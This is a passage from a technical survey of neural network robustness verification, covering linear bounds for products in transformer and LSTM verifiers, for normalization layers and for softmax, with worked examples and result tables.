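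### Fixed planes in the first transformer verifier

The first verifier for transformers, from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, uses the same two planes for every product:

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

Shi and colleagues derived the planes by minimizing the volume between them. They found two solutions of equal volume for each plane and adopted the first. The choice is arbitrary, because swapping the names of the two factors leaves the lower plane unchanged but replaces the upper plane with the other solution.

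The formula is fast because it needs no search, which matters because a transformer contains many products. An attention score in a head with 64 coordinates is a sum of 64 products, and their gaps add up. If every query and key interval has width 0.1, each rectangle has area 0.01, so the total error of the fixed lower planes is 0.16 on average and at most 0.64. Halving all the widths divides these errors by four.

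The experiments used classifiers that label a review as positive or negative. One word's embedding (the vector that represents it) could move by a limited Euclidean distance. Besides interval arithmetic, the table includes the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the label, which is an upper limit on the true radius. The figures are averages over 10 sentences each from Yelp and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST).

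| Data and number of layers | Intervals | Planes | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Bounding the product with planes gives a usable certified radius, which would otherwise be close to zero. But the radius shrinks quickly relative to the upper limit as the network gets deeper. On Yelp, it falls from 48 percent of that limit with one layer to 7 percent with three.

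Products can also make bounds slow to compute. Each output position of an attention layer depends on every input position, so back-substitution through attention has to keep coefficients for all pairs of positions. Shi and colleagues instead propagate linear bounds forward through the attention layers, as functions of the perturbed words only, and use back-substitution for the rest. On a reduced Yelp model, this took 26 seconds, compared with 140 for back-substitution throughout, and the average radius was nearly the same (0.946 and 0.947). Propagating all bounds forward took 12 seconds but reduced the average radius to 0.599.

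### Tuning the mixture

GenBaB makes $\alpha$ a free parameter, with one value for the lower plane and another for the upper plane of each product. Gradient descent tunes these values together with the tangent points and slopes of the other operations. Shi and colleagues explain that the 2020 planes are optimal only for the product itself, not for the network's final bounds.

The benefit of tuning varies. The researchers tested it on two of their LSTMs and four vision transformers, all of which classify small colour photographs. Vision transformers treat patches of an image as words. The researchers removed every case that untuned lines could already prove and every case with a known counterexample. Tuning then proved 16 and 9 of 100 remaining cases on the LSTMs and 22 of 300 on the transformers. The tuning covered every nonlinear operation, so the products account for only part of this gain.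 On the power-grid benchmark, the verifier proved 16 of 23 properties without splitting and 22 with it, and an attack found a counterexample to the remaining one.

Splitting either factor's interval in half tightens the bounds on the product, because it halves the area of the input rectangle and therefore the largest gap. The bounds on each half are still inexact unless one factor's interval is a single point.

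### BuFFeT: the better plane as a ReLU

BuFFeT, from Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reaches the same mixtures by a different route. Call the two lower planes $L_1$ and $L_2$ and the two upper planes $U_1$ and $U_2$. The better plane at each point is

$$\max(L_1, L_2) = L_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(L_2 - L_1), \qquad \min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

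Both formulas are exact but not linear. To make them linear and keep them sound, BuFFeT replaces ReLU$(z)$ by its lower line $\alpha z$, with any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The upper line is never needed, because the minus sign in the second formula turns a lower bound on ReLU into an upper bound on the product. The first formula becomes

$$L_1 + \alpha(L_2 - L_1) = (1-\alpha)L_1 + \alpha L_2.$$

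Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the fixed planes of 2020, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the other pair.

Writing the product in this form lets Liu and colleagues use existing methods for choosing ReLU slopes. The rule-based variant, r-BuFFeT, applies CROWN's area rule, which sets $\alpha$ to 1 if the positive part of the ReLU's input range is longer and to 0 if the negative part is longer.

This rule cannot choose between the two planes when it uses the range of $L_2 - L_1$ over the plain rectangle, although the ReLU form hides this. That range always runs from $-A$ to $A$, so its positive and negative parts are equally long, which agrees with the equal volumes above. In the worked example, $L_2 - L_1 = 3x + 3y - 6$ ranges from −9 to 9. A tighter range for $L_2 - L_1$ can break the tie, but not for the scores in the first attention layer. There the queries and keys are affine functions of a symmetric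 input set, so even the exact range is symmetric. The published results for r-BuFFeT differ from those of the fixed planes, so its code must either obtain asymmetric ranges somewhere or break some ties in favour of the second plane.

The optimized variant, o-BuFFeT, treats every $\alpha$ as a free variable. It uses the optimizer Adam to minimize $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the lower bound on the margin, and stops as soon as $m$ is positive.

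Liu and colleagues compared both variants with the fixed planes on ten models for classifying reviews, using 140 tasks for each model. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. In each task, one word's embedding could change, and the verifier searched for the largest provable radius.

The gains grew with depth. With one layer, the three methods performed about equally on SST, and BuFFeT was slightly ahead on Yelp. With six layers, the radius was up to 1.8 times as large with the rule and up to 3.6 times as large with optimization. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was a factor of about 2.7. These figures are the best single cases, so typical gains are smaller. The gains probably grow with depth because each improvement carries through more layers, where tighter intervals make the next rectangles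 smaller.

BuFFeT's rule certified a smaller radius than the fixed planes in a few tasks, on the six-layer Yelp model and on both versions of TinyBERT. Optimization did worse than the fixed planes once, on the three-layer Yelp model, and this was avoidable. In one published run, o-BuFFeT started from random values of $\alpha$ and needed about 600 steps to overtake the fixed planes. A search that starts at $\alpha = 0$ and keeps the best bound it finds can never do worse than the fixed planes at the same radius. Liu and colleagues propose such a start as future work.

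Optimization is also slow. On the six-layer SST model, the average time per task was 11 seconds with the fixed planes, 13 with the rule and 974 with optimization. Across all the models, o-BuFFeT took 34 to 97 times as long as the fixed planes.

The comparison shows that choosing planes for the whole network matters, but it does not show an advantage over GenBaB, which had already tuned the same mixtures. What the ReLU form adds is access to other ReLU techniques. For example, a verifier could split the new ReLU at zero, which cuts the rectangle along a diagonal and leaves a single best plane on each side. (Liu and colleagues also combined BuFFeT with tighter softmax bounds.)

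Liu and colleagues point out that a larger certified radius does not necessarily protect against more word substitutions, because a ball around a word's embedding may contain few other real words. This limitation applies to all these tests on reviews.

### LSTM gates as one surface

In an LSTM, the factors of a product are activations, as in $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$. A verifier can bound the sigmoid, the tanh and their product separately, or it can look for planes that bound the whole surface from above and below.

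POPQORN takes the second approach. It bounds $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ and $\sigma(x)\,y$ directly with planes, which it finds by solving a constrained optimization problem with gradient descent. Back-substitution then uses these planes like any others. The search is slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for those with 14.

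*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaces the search with exact formulas for the bounding planes. It distinguishes cases by the ranges of the two inputs and derives a formula for each. It treats $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ and $\sigma(x)\,y$ as separate operations and describes the set of possible values by a zonotope, a shape that records how different neurons depend on the same input changes.

An example suggests how much tighter a joint bound can be. Consider the product of sigmoid($x$) and tanh($y$), with $x$ and $y$ both in [−2, 2]. The steep lines for sigmoid and tanh from earlier sections, combined with the better McCormick plane for the product, give an upper plane with height 0.417 at the centre. The best single plane above the surface has height 0.375 there. The lower planes mirror the upper ones, because changing the sign of $y$ changes the sign of the product. Decomposition therefore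 adds 11 percent to the volume between the planes, far less than it adds for SiLU, where both factors depend on the same variable.

Results on whole networks also favor decomposition. LinSyn's joint bounds did slightly worse than decomposition on these gates. In the GenBaB experiments, α,β-CROWN with separate, tuned bounds proved 82 of 100 cases on an LSTM for handwritten digits, compared with 63 for PROVER, a verifier with a specialized relaxation for recurrent networks.

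Ko and colleagues also tested plain recurrent networks, which have no gates and so no products. The networks read a handwritten digit in 4, 7 or 14 pieces, and each pixel could change by up to the radius. The table compares the average certified radius with the average size of the changes an attack needed, for networks with 32 hidden neurons.

| Steps | Plain network: certified / attack | LSTM: certified / attack |
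|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 / 0.2561 | 0.0202 / 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0131 / 0.2424 | 0.0165 / 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0083 / 0.2891 | 0.0099 / 0.3148 |

For the LSTM, the attack's changes are 13 times as large as the certified radius at four steps and 32 times as large at 14. For the plain network, which has no products, the ratio grows from 13 to 35. Since the gap widens with the number of steps in both networks, the products do not seem to be the main source of looseness when the planes are good.

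### When the factors are not independent

The McCormick planes are the best possible only if $x$ and $y$ can take every combination of values in the rectangle. A square is the extreme exception, because its two factors are always equal. For $x \in [-1, 2]$, treating $x \cdot x$ as a product of two independent variables gives the interval $[-2, 4]$, although the true range is $[0, 4]$.

The planes have the same defect. With $y = x$, both upper planes become $x + 2$, which is the chord of $x^2$, so the upper bound loses nothing. The lower planes become $-2x - 1$ and $4x - 4$, the tangents at the two endpoints. Mixtures of these two are looser than the tangents in between. The mixture with slope 0 is the constant −2, which is 2 below the tangent with the same slope. The gap is largest at slope 1, where it is 2.25, a quarter of the squared width.

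A verifier should therefore recognize a square and bound it as a convex function of one variable. The 2020 transformer verifier does this and chooses the tangent so that the lower line stays non-negative, because a square root may follow.

Queries and keys fall between these extremes. They are different functions of the same words, so some combinations in the rectangle cannot occur. The planes remain sound, and back-substitution recovers part of the dependence when it writes both factors in terms of the input. The identity

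$$xy = \tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

can recover more. Suppose $x$ lies in [0, 1] and $y = 1 - x$. The upper McCormick planes are $x$ and $y$, and their best mixture gives an upper bound of 1/2. With the identity, back-substitution finds that $x + y$ is always 1, so the first square contributes exactly 1/4. The second square is never negative, which gives an upper bound of 1/4, the true maximum. For independent factors with equally wide intervals, the chord of the first square and the midpoint tangent of the second reproduce the equal mixture of the upper planes, so the identity costs no volume there. It does require two extra back-substitution passes per product, one for the range of the sum and one for the range of the difference.

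## Bounding reciprocals, square roots and normalization layers

Normalization layers rescale a network's activations to a standard size, which keeps training stable. *Stronger Normalization Free Transformers* (Chen, 2026) lists batch, layer and root mean square (RMS) normalization as the three most widely used kinds. All three divide by a measure of how large or spread out the activations are. For a verifier, the important difference is whether that measure depends on the input.

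### Batch normalization

Batch normalization computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

separately for each feature. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero (not the perturbation radius of earlier sections). Once training ends, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are stored numbers, so the layer is affine. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the slope of the unscaled layer as $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$, with no influence of one feature on another.

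For example, with $\mu = 2$, $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon = 4$, $\gamma = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the layer is $y = 1.5x - 2$. A verifier can merge it into the neighbouring affine layer without losing precision.

### Layer and RMS normalization

Layer normalization computes the mean and variance afresh for each input, across the $n$ features of one vector:

$$\mu = \frac1n \sum_j x_j, \qquad v = \frac1n \sum_j (x_j - \mu)^2, \qquad y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}} + \beta_i.$$

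RMS normalization divides each $x_i$ by $\sqrt{q + \varepsilon}$, where $q$ is the average of the squares $x_j^2$, without first subtracting the mean. A transformer normalizes each word's vector separately.

Subtracting the mean, averaging, and applying the scale and shift are affine. The four nonlinear steps are squaring, taking the square root, taking the reciprocal, and multiplying the reciprocal by the numerator.

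Plain interval arithmetic loses precision even on the affine steps. The documentation of *Transformer Components* in LeanCert, a library of verified interval arithmetic, gives an example in which every feature lies in [0.9, 1.1]. The mean then lies in the same interval, so $x - \mu$ gets the range [−0.2, 0.2]. If all features are always equal, the true difference is zero. If the $n$ features vary independently, its range is $\pm 0.2(1 - 1/n)$. Back-substitution gives the exact range in both cases.

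### The reciprocal

For $q$ in $[l, u]$ with $l > 0$, the function $1/q$ is convex, so the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line. The chord's slope is $(1/u - 1/l)/(u - l) = -1/(lu)$, and the tangent at $d$ has slope $-1/d^2$. Therefore

$$\frac{2}{d} - \frac{q}{d^2} \;\le\; \frac1q \;\le\; \frac1l + \frac1u - \frac{q}{lu}.$$

The two lines are parallel when $d = \sqrt{lu}$. On [1, 4] this gives $d = 2$, an upper line of $1.25 - 0.25q$ and a lower line of $1 - 0.25q$. The vertical gap between them is 0.25.

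The lower line reaches zero at $q = 4$, and it would go below zero on an interval with a larger ratio $u/l$. On [1, 9], the parallel tangent is $\tfrac23 - \tfrac{q}{9}$, which is −1/3 at the right end, although the reciprocal of a positive number is always positive. In a normalization layer, a negative factor would reverse the sign of the feature it multiplies. The tangent at $d$ crosses zero at $q = 2d$, so it is non-negative on the whole interval exactly when $d \ge u/2$. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) therefore set $d$ to the larger of $\sqrt{lu}$ and $u/2$ in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*.

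Shi and colleagues use the tangent at the midpoint $(l + u)/2$ in their 2020 transformer verifier. The midpoint always exceeds $u/2$, so it needs no correction, and its tangent gives the least area between the lines. On [1, 4] this tangent is $0.8 - 0.16q$, and the area falls from 0.75 to 0.675.

Shi and colleagues bound a quotient $x/y$ by first bounding $1/y$ and then applying McCormick planes to $x \cdot (1/y)$, because they found a quotient harder to bound directly with planes than a product. Checking a plane at the four corners of the rectangle is enough for a product, but a plane that is sound at all four corners can fail for a quotient in the middle of an edge. With $x$ fixed at 1, for example, the chord of $1/y$ equals the function at both ends and lies above it in between, so it is not a lower bound. Their numerical example puts the smallest gap inside the rectangle, which is impossible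 for positive $y$, but their conclusion holds because a plane can still fail on an edge.

### Square roots, squares and inverse square roots

The same rule gives lines for the other steps.

| Function on $[l, u]$ | Chord | Tangent at $d$ | When the lower line is non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/q$, $l > 0$ | upper: $\dfrac{l + u - q}{lu}$ | lower: $\dfrac{2d - q}{d^2}$ | $d \ge u/2$ |
| $\sqrt{v}$, $l \ge 0$ | lower: $\dfrac{v + \sqrt{lu}}{\sqrt l + \sqrt u}$ | upper: $\dfrac{v + d}{2\sqrt d}$ | always |
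| $z^2$ | upper: $(l + u)z - lu$ | lower: $2dz - d^2$ | $d \le 2l$ if $l > 0$; $d \ge 2u$ if $u < 0$; otherwise $d = 0$ |
| $1/\sqrt{v}$, $l > 0$ | upper: $\dfrac{l + u + \sqrt{lu} - v}{\sqrt{lu}\,(\sqrt l + \sqrt u)}$ | lower: $\dfrac{3d - v}{2d\sqrt d}$ | $d \ge u/3$ |

For squares, Shi and colleagues put the tangent point at the midpoint of the interval and move it if the line would become negative. For a positive interval, they give the tangent point as the maximum of $(l+u)/2$ and $2l$, but keeping the line nonnegative requires the minimum. On [1, 5], the maximum gives the line $6z - 9$, which equals −3 at $z = 1$, while the minimum gives $4z - 4$, which is nonnegative on the whole interval.

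Bounding $1/\sqrt v$ in one step has only a small advantage over bounding the square root and the reciprocal in turn. For $v$ in [1, 4], the direct upper line is $(7 - v)/6$. In two steps, $s = \sqrt v$ lies in [1, 2], where the chord of $1/s$ is $1.5 - 0.5s$. Substituting the lower line $(v + 2)/3$ for $s$ gives the same upper line, $(7 - v)/6$. The lower lines also agree if both tangents touch at the same value of $v$. If each step uses the tangent at the midpoint of its own interval, the lower line at the centre of [1, 4] is 0.631, compared with 0.632 for the direct midpoint tangent. The looseness of bounds on normalization layers must therefore come from somewhere else.

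### When the variance bound reaches zero

The four features (2, 1, −1, −2) have mean 0 and variance 2.5. If each feature can move independently by up to $\delta$, each centred feature $x_i - \mu$ can move by up to $1.5\delta$.

At $\delta = 4/3$, the centred features have the ranges [0, 4], [−1, 3], [−3, 1] and [−4, 0]. All four contain zero, so the non-negative lower line for every square is the constant 0, and the lower bound on the variance is 0. The true minimum is 0.222. Any one of the squares can be zero, but they can't all be zero at once because the first uncentred feature is at least 2/3 and the last is at most −2/3.

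The inverse square root then makes the bounds much looser. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the computed upper bound on $1/\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}$ is 316, while its true maximum is 2.12. With the true upper limit of 8.28 on the variance in both cases, the chord of the inverse square root has a slope of −38 instead of −0.22, which magnifies any looseness in the variance 170 times as much. Shi and colleagues identify this as the main problem with standard layer normalization, since many centred features have ranges that cross zero at larger perturbations.

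Without $\varepsilon$, the upper bound would be infinite. A larger constant would tighten the bound, and so would a floor under the variance, which *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) describes as an option in some implementations. A floor of 0.1 would limit the factor to 3.2. However, the floor has to be part of the network, because a verifier that adds one only to its own calculation is verifying a different function.

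A verifier that treats each square as a product of two independent numbers even gets a negative lower bound on the variance, −1.5 in the example. Computing the variance as the average square minus the squared mean can also give a negative bound. If we add 10 to every feature, which doesn't change the variance, and let each feature move by 0.5, the average square is at least 92.75 and the squared mean is at most 110.25. Interval arithmetic then gives a lower bound of −17.5, although the true minimum is 1.25. Raising a negative bound to zero is sound, but the verifier must then allow for division by $\sqrt\varepsilon$ again.

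There is a better lower bound. The variance is the smallest average squared distance from the features to any single number $c$, so its minimum over independent intervals $[l_i, u_i]$ is

$$\min_c \; \frac1n \sum_i \operatorname{dist}\bigl(c, [l_i, u_i]\bigr)^2,$$

where the distance is zero if $c$ lies in the interval. This is a convex problem in one variable, which bisection solves quickly. At $\delta = 4/3$ the best $c$ is 0, and the distances 2/3, 0, 0 and 2/3 give 0.222. The minimum is zero only if all the intervals have a point in common. If the features depend on each other, the result is still a sound bound, though it may be loose.

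A verifier that tunes its tangent points can reach the same value with lines. The variance is a convex function of the whole vector, so its tangent plane at the minimizing vector has the same minimum over the box as the variance. In the example, the tangent points for the four squares are 2/3, 0, 0 and −2/3. The fixed rule sets the first and last to zero because it handles each square separately.

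RMS normalization does not have this loss when the features are independent, because there is no shared mean and all the $x_j^2$ can reach their minimums at the same time.

### The numerator and the denominator move together

Even with an exact variance range, the bounds on the normalized values are loose. The table gives the highest normalized value of the first feature in the example, before scale and shift. Each value in the two calculated columns is the largest numerator times the largest factor $1/\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}$.

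| Each feature moves by | Lowest variance: fixed tangents / exact | Highest value, fixed tangents | Highest value, exact variance | True highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.125 / 1.25 | 2.59 | 2.46 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 1.69 |
| 4/3 | 0 / 0.222 | 1,265 | 8.49 | 1.73 |

The calculation combines a first feature far from the mean with the smallest possible variance. These cannot occur together, because a feature far from the mean makes the variance large.

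Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on layer normalization even when only the scale of the input is uncertain. *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026) gives the identity $\mathrm{LN}(ax) = \mathrm{LN}(x)$ for every positive $a$, in the limit where $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. So if the whole vector is multiplied by an unknown factor $a$ between 1 and 2, the output doesn't change. But interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and the reciprocal separately. The numerator ranges from 1 to 2 times its original value and the reciprocal from 0.5 to 1 times, so the bounds on their product range from 0.5 to 2 times the true value.

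Linear bounds recover much of this lost precision. The reciprocal is at most $1.5 - 0.5a$. Substituting this into the average of the two upper McCormick planes cancels the terms in $a$ and gives an upper bound of 1.25. The tangent at $\sqrt2$ and the better lower plane give a lower bound of 0.914. The resulting range, [0.914, 1.25], is less than a quarter as wide as the interval result, but it is still not a single point.

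### A range that always holds

Layer normalization also has a limit that needs no information about the input. Write $z_i$ for the normalized values before scale and shift. They add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most $n$ (exactly $n$ if $\varepsilon = 0$). Since $z_1$ is minus the sum of the others, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$z_1^2 = \Bigl(\sum_{j \ge 2} z_j\Bigr)^2 \le (n-1) \sum_{j \ge 2} z_j^2 \le (n-1)(n - z_1^2).$$

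Collecting the terms in $z_1^2$ gives $z_1^2 \le n - 1$, so

$$|z_i| \le \sqrt{n-1}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, a vector reaches this limit when all but one of its features are equal. For RMS normalization, the values need not sum to zero, and the limit is $\sqrt n$.

A verifier can intersect this range with the one it computed, which is called clipping. In the four-feature example the limit is 1.732, which improves every calculated value in the table and reduces the 1,265 in the last row to almost exactly the true maximum.

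Clipping helps real networks less, because the limit grows with $n$. The normalized values have an average square of about 1, but with 768 features the limit on each is 27.7. Clipping also gives only constant bounds, which don't capture how the output depends on the input, so a verifier should keep its sloped planes wherever they are tighter.

The limit is more useful when a verifier applies it to the next affine layer as a whole. For a weighted sum of normalized values, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

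$$\Bigl|\sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr| \le \sqrt n\,\Bigl(\sum_i (w_i - \bar w)^2\Bigr)^{1/2},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight and the $w_i$ include the scale $\gamma_i$. If half of 768 weights are 1 and half are −1, this bound is 768. Clipping each value separately and adding the results gives about 21,000.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the limit on individual values to keep the standard deviation in their models. After scaling, each output's range is at most $2|\gamma_i|\sqrt{n-1}$ wide, regardless of the size of the perturbation or the number of earlier layers, so errors from those layers cannot grow without limit.

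### Leaving the variance out

Shi and colleagues, who built the first transformer verifier, avoided the problem by replacing layer normalization in their models with $\gamma_i(x_i - \mu) + \beta_i$, which is affine. They also trained models with standard layer normalization and measured the difference. They used the same test as for their product bounds, and the last column gives the average certified radius as a share of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label.

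| Data and number of layers | Accuracy: with / without variance | Certified radius: with / without | Share of distance to nearest such word: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 91.7% / 91.5% | 0.019 / 0.483 | 0.13% / 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 92.0% / 91.5% | 0.002 / 0.149 | 0.016% / 14% |
| SST, 1 | 83.0% / 83.2% | 0.013 / 0.454 | 0.08% / 69% |
| SST, 2 | 82.5% / 83.5% | 0.003 / 0.315 | 0.02% / 50% |

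Keeping the division by the standard deviation reduced the radius by a factor of between 25 and about 100, while removing it changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. It is fairer to compare the radii as shares of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, because a standard model normalizes its embeddings at the start, so their overall size hardly matters. In standard models that word was about 15 units away instead of about 1, so by this measure the loss is even greater, a factor of several hundred or more. Models with no normalization had nearly the same radii as those that only subtracted the mean, so the division accounts for almost the whole loss.

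These figures apply to the 2020 bounding lines, which use fixed tangent points and fixed McCormick planes. Tuned lines and an exact variance bound should reduce the loss, though the example above suggests that much of it would remain.

The modified models became a common test case. Liu and colleagues also used normalization without the variance in their 2026 experiments with BuFFeT. Their standard transformers reached 82 to 83 percent accuracy on SST and 91 percent on Yelp. BuFFeT's larger radii therefore provide no evidence about models that divide by the standard deviation.

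*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a verifier that describes sets of activations with zonotopes adapted to Euclidean and similar perturbations. DeepT's reported average certified radii are 28 times as large as those of the previous best method. This gain comes from the whole verifier, including its treatment of softmax and dot products, so it does not show how much of the loss from normalization DeepT recovers.

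### Verifying models that keep the division

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested their method on BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which have full layer normalization. They use sets described by polynomials instead of lines, and try to certify that an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same word. For one head in the first layer of GPT-2 small, they certified this on all 60 test sentences when every embedding coordinate could move by 0.0005, and on 95 percent at 0.001. At 0.002 the certification failed. By the paper's calibration, perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token.

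The published rates are weaker evidence for deeper layers and whole networks. There, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation, estimates the approximation error from samples, and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The samples can miss the worst case. An attack found no counterexample in 450 trials, but this does not prove that none exists. A closed-form error bound is available as a fallback, but it is much looser.

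Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, keep RMS normalization in every layer of small recurrent models, including Mamba, and compute bounds with interval arithmetic alone. They prove that for some of these models, all the looseness in the bounds comes from the calculation within each time step, where normalization, a linear map, a convolution and SiLU act together, and that carrying the intervals from one step to the next adds none. This looseness was large in the models trained without regard to verification. When they included the certificate in the training objective from the start, small models of one type kept over 80 percent accuracy on one task and remained certifiable even with long perturbed contexts. Normalization is thus compatible with useful interval bounds, at least in small models trained to favour them.

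A designer who can still choose the architecture has other options. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) introduces BandNorm, a continuous normalization made of affine pieces. A verifier can treat it exactly as long as all permitted inputs fall on the same piece, but it may return "unknown" if they cross a boundary. The paper also tests a version without the final normalization, in which each output score is an affine function of the last hidden vector. If $m_t$ is the margin over a competing output $t$, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the weight vectors of the correct output and the competitor, the exact certified radius for changes to that vector is

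$$\min_{t \ne y} \frac{m_t}{\|u_y - u_t\|_1},$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights.

Chen replaces normalization layers with functions that act on each feature separately, and reports that well-designed ones outperform normalization. Because these functions have no denominator shared across features, a verifier can treat such a layer as an ordinary activation and bound it with one pair of lines per feature.

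## Bounding softmax

Attention layers use softmax to turn $K$ scores $x_1, \dots, x_K$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne j} e^{x_k - x_j}}.$$

The two forms are equal, but the second, which uses only score differences, is better suited to verification. In the first form, $x_j$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so bounding them separately combines values that cannot occur together. With three scores in [−1, 1], the numerator lies in [0.37, 2.72] and the denominator in [1.10, 8.15]. Dividing these intervals gives [0.045, 2.46], although no weight can exceed 1. The second form gives the true range, [0.063, 0.787]. It is also more numerically stable and doesn't require bounding a product, whereas the 2020 transformer verifier of Shi and colleagues must bound the product of $e^{x_j}$ and the reciprocal of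 the sum.

Many classifiers also end with a softmax. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so a verifier can leave it out when the property concerns only which class has the highest score. The verifier needs softmax bounds at the output only when the property concerns the probabilities themselves.

### Constant bounds

The formulas below are for the first weight, $p_1$; the others work the same way. Write $d_k = x_k - x_1$ and suppose that $d_k$ lies in $[a_k, b_k]$. Since $p_1$ falls whenever a difference grows,

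$$\underline p = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{b_k}} \;\le\; p_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{a_k}} = \overline p.$$

Often a verifier has only the score box, which gives an independent interval $[l_k, u_k]$ for each score. It can then use $a_k = l_k - u_1$ and $b_k = u_k - l_1$. The resulting bounds on softmax are exact for the box because softmax reaches them at two opposite corners.

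Back-substitution on the difference between two scores can give a narrower range than subtracting their separate bounds. If three scores in [−1, 1] are always equal, every difference is zero and the constant bounds give exactly 1/3. Using only the scores' individual ranges gives [0.063, 0.787].

### Lines for the exponential and the reciprocal

To keep some dependence on the scores, the earliest linear bounds split softmax into two steps, the sum $q = 1 + \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{d_k}$ and the reciprocal $p_1 = 1/q$. The exponential is convex, so for each difference $d$ in $[a, b]$

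$$e^{t}(d - t + 1) \;\le\; e^{d} \;\le\; \frac{(b - d)\,e^{a} + (d - a)\,e^{b}}{b - a},$$

where $t$ is the tangent point.

The tangents must keep the lower bound on the sum positive, because the sum is a denominator. With three scores in [−1, 1], both differences lie in [−2, 2]. The tangent at the midpoint is $1 + d$, which equals −1 at $d = -2$, so the lower bound on $q$ would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the reciprocal would have no finite upper bound. The tangent at $t$ crosses zero at $d = t - 1$, so it is non-negative on the whole interval exactly when $t \le a + 1$.

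Shi and colleagues therefore take the smaller of the midpoint and $a + 1 - 0.01$. They bound all $K$ exponentials this way. The sum has no constant 1, so they subtract 0.01 to keep the total strictly positive. Wei and colleagues describe a version that uses score differences and takes the smaller of $a + 1$ and the point where the tangent is parallel to the chord.

In the example this gives $t = -1$ and

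$$2.472 + 0.368\,(d_2 + d_3) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 8.524 + 1.813\,(d_2 + d_3),$$

so the verifier knows that $q$ lies in [1, 15.78]. The reciprocal's chord and tangent on this interval follow from the previous section. Both slope downwards, so the lower bound on $p_1$ uses the upper bound on $q$, and vice versa. The result is approximately

$$0.117 - 0.029\,(d_2 + d_3) \;\le\; p_1 \;\le\; 0.907 - 0.023\,(d_2 + d_3).$$

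The upper plane never drops below 0.813 on this box, so the constant bound 0.787 is tighter everywhere. Wei and colleagues found the same weakness in tests on random scores. When $p_1$ was one of the smaller weights, the average gap between the composed upper bound and softmax was at least ten times the gap for the constant bound.

### Keeping the curves

The composed bound is loose because each step replaces a curve with a line, and the second line has to allow for the error of the first. Wei and colleagues require only that the lower bound be convex and the upper bound concave, so they replace a curve only where its curvature would violate this. The verifier then takes a single tangent plane to each bound, which is valid because a convex function lies above all its tangent planes and a concave function lies below them.

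Applied to the exponential and the reciprocal, this gives the "ER" bounds. The lower bound needs chords for the exponentials but keeps the reciprocal, and the upper bound keeps the exponentials and needs a chord only for the reciprocal:

$$L^{\mathrm{ER}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ge 2} \mathrm{chord}(e^{d_k})}, \qquad U^{\mathrm{ER}} = \overline p + \underline p - \overline p\,\underline p\,\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{d_k}\Bigr).$$

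A second pair starts from the logarithm of the weight, $\log p_1 = -\mathrm{LSE}$, where $\mathrm{LSE} = \log\bigl(1 + \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{d_k}\bigr)$ is the log-sum-exp function. This function is convex, so its negative is concave and can stay in an upper bound. Only the final exponential, which turns $\log p_1$ back into $p_1$, needs a chord:

$$U^{\mathrm{LSE}} = \underline p + (\overline p - \underline p)\,\frac{-\log \underline p - \mathrm{LSE}}{\log \overline p - \log \underline p}.$$

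For the lower bound with more than two scores, Wei and colleagues return to the first form of softmax, keep $e^{x_1}$ in the numerator, and replace the exponentials in the denominator by chords:

$$L^{\mathrm{LSE}} = \frac{e^{x_1}}{\sum_k \mathrm{chord}(e^{x_k})}.$$

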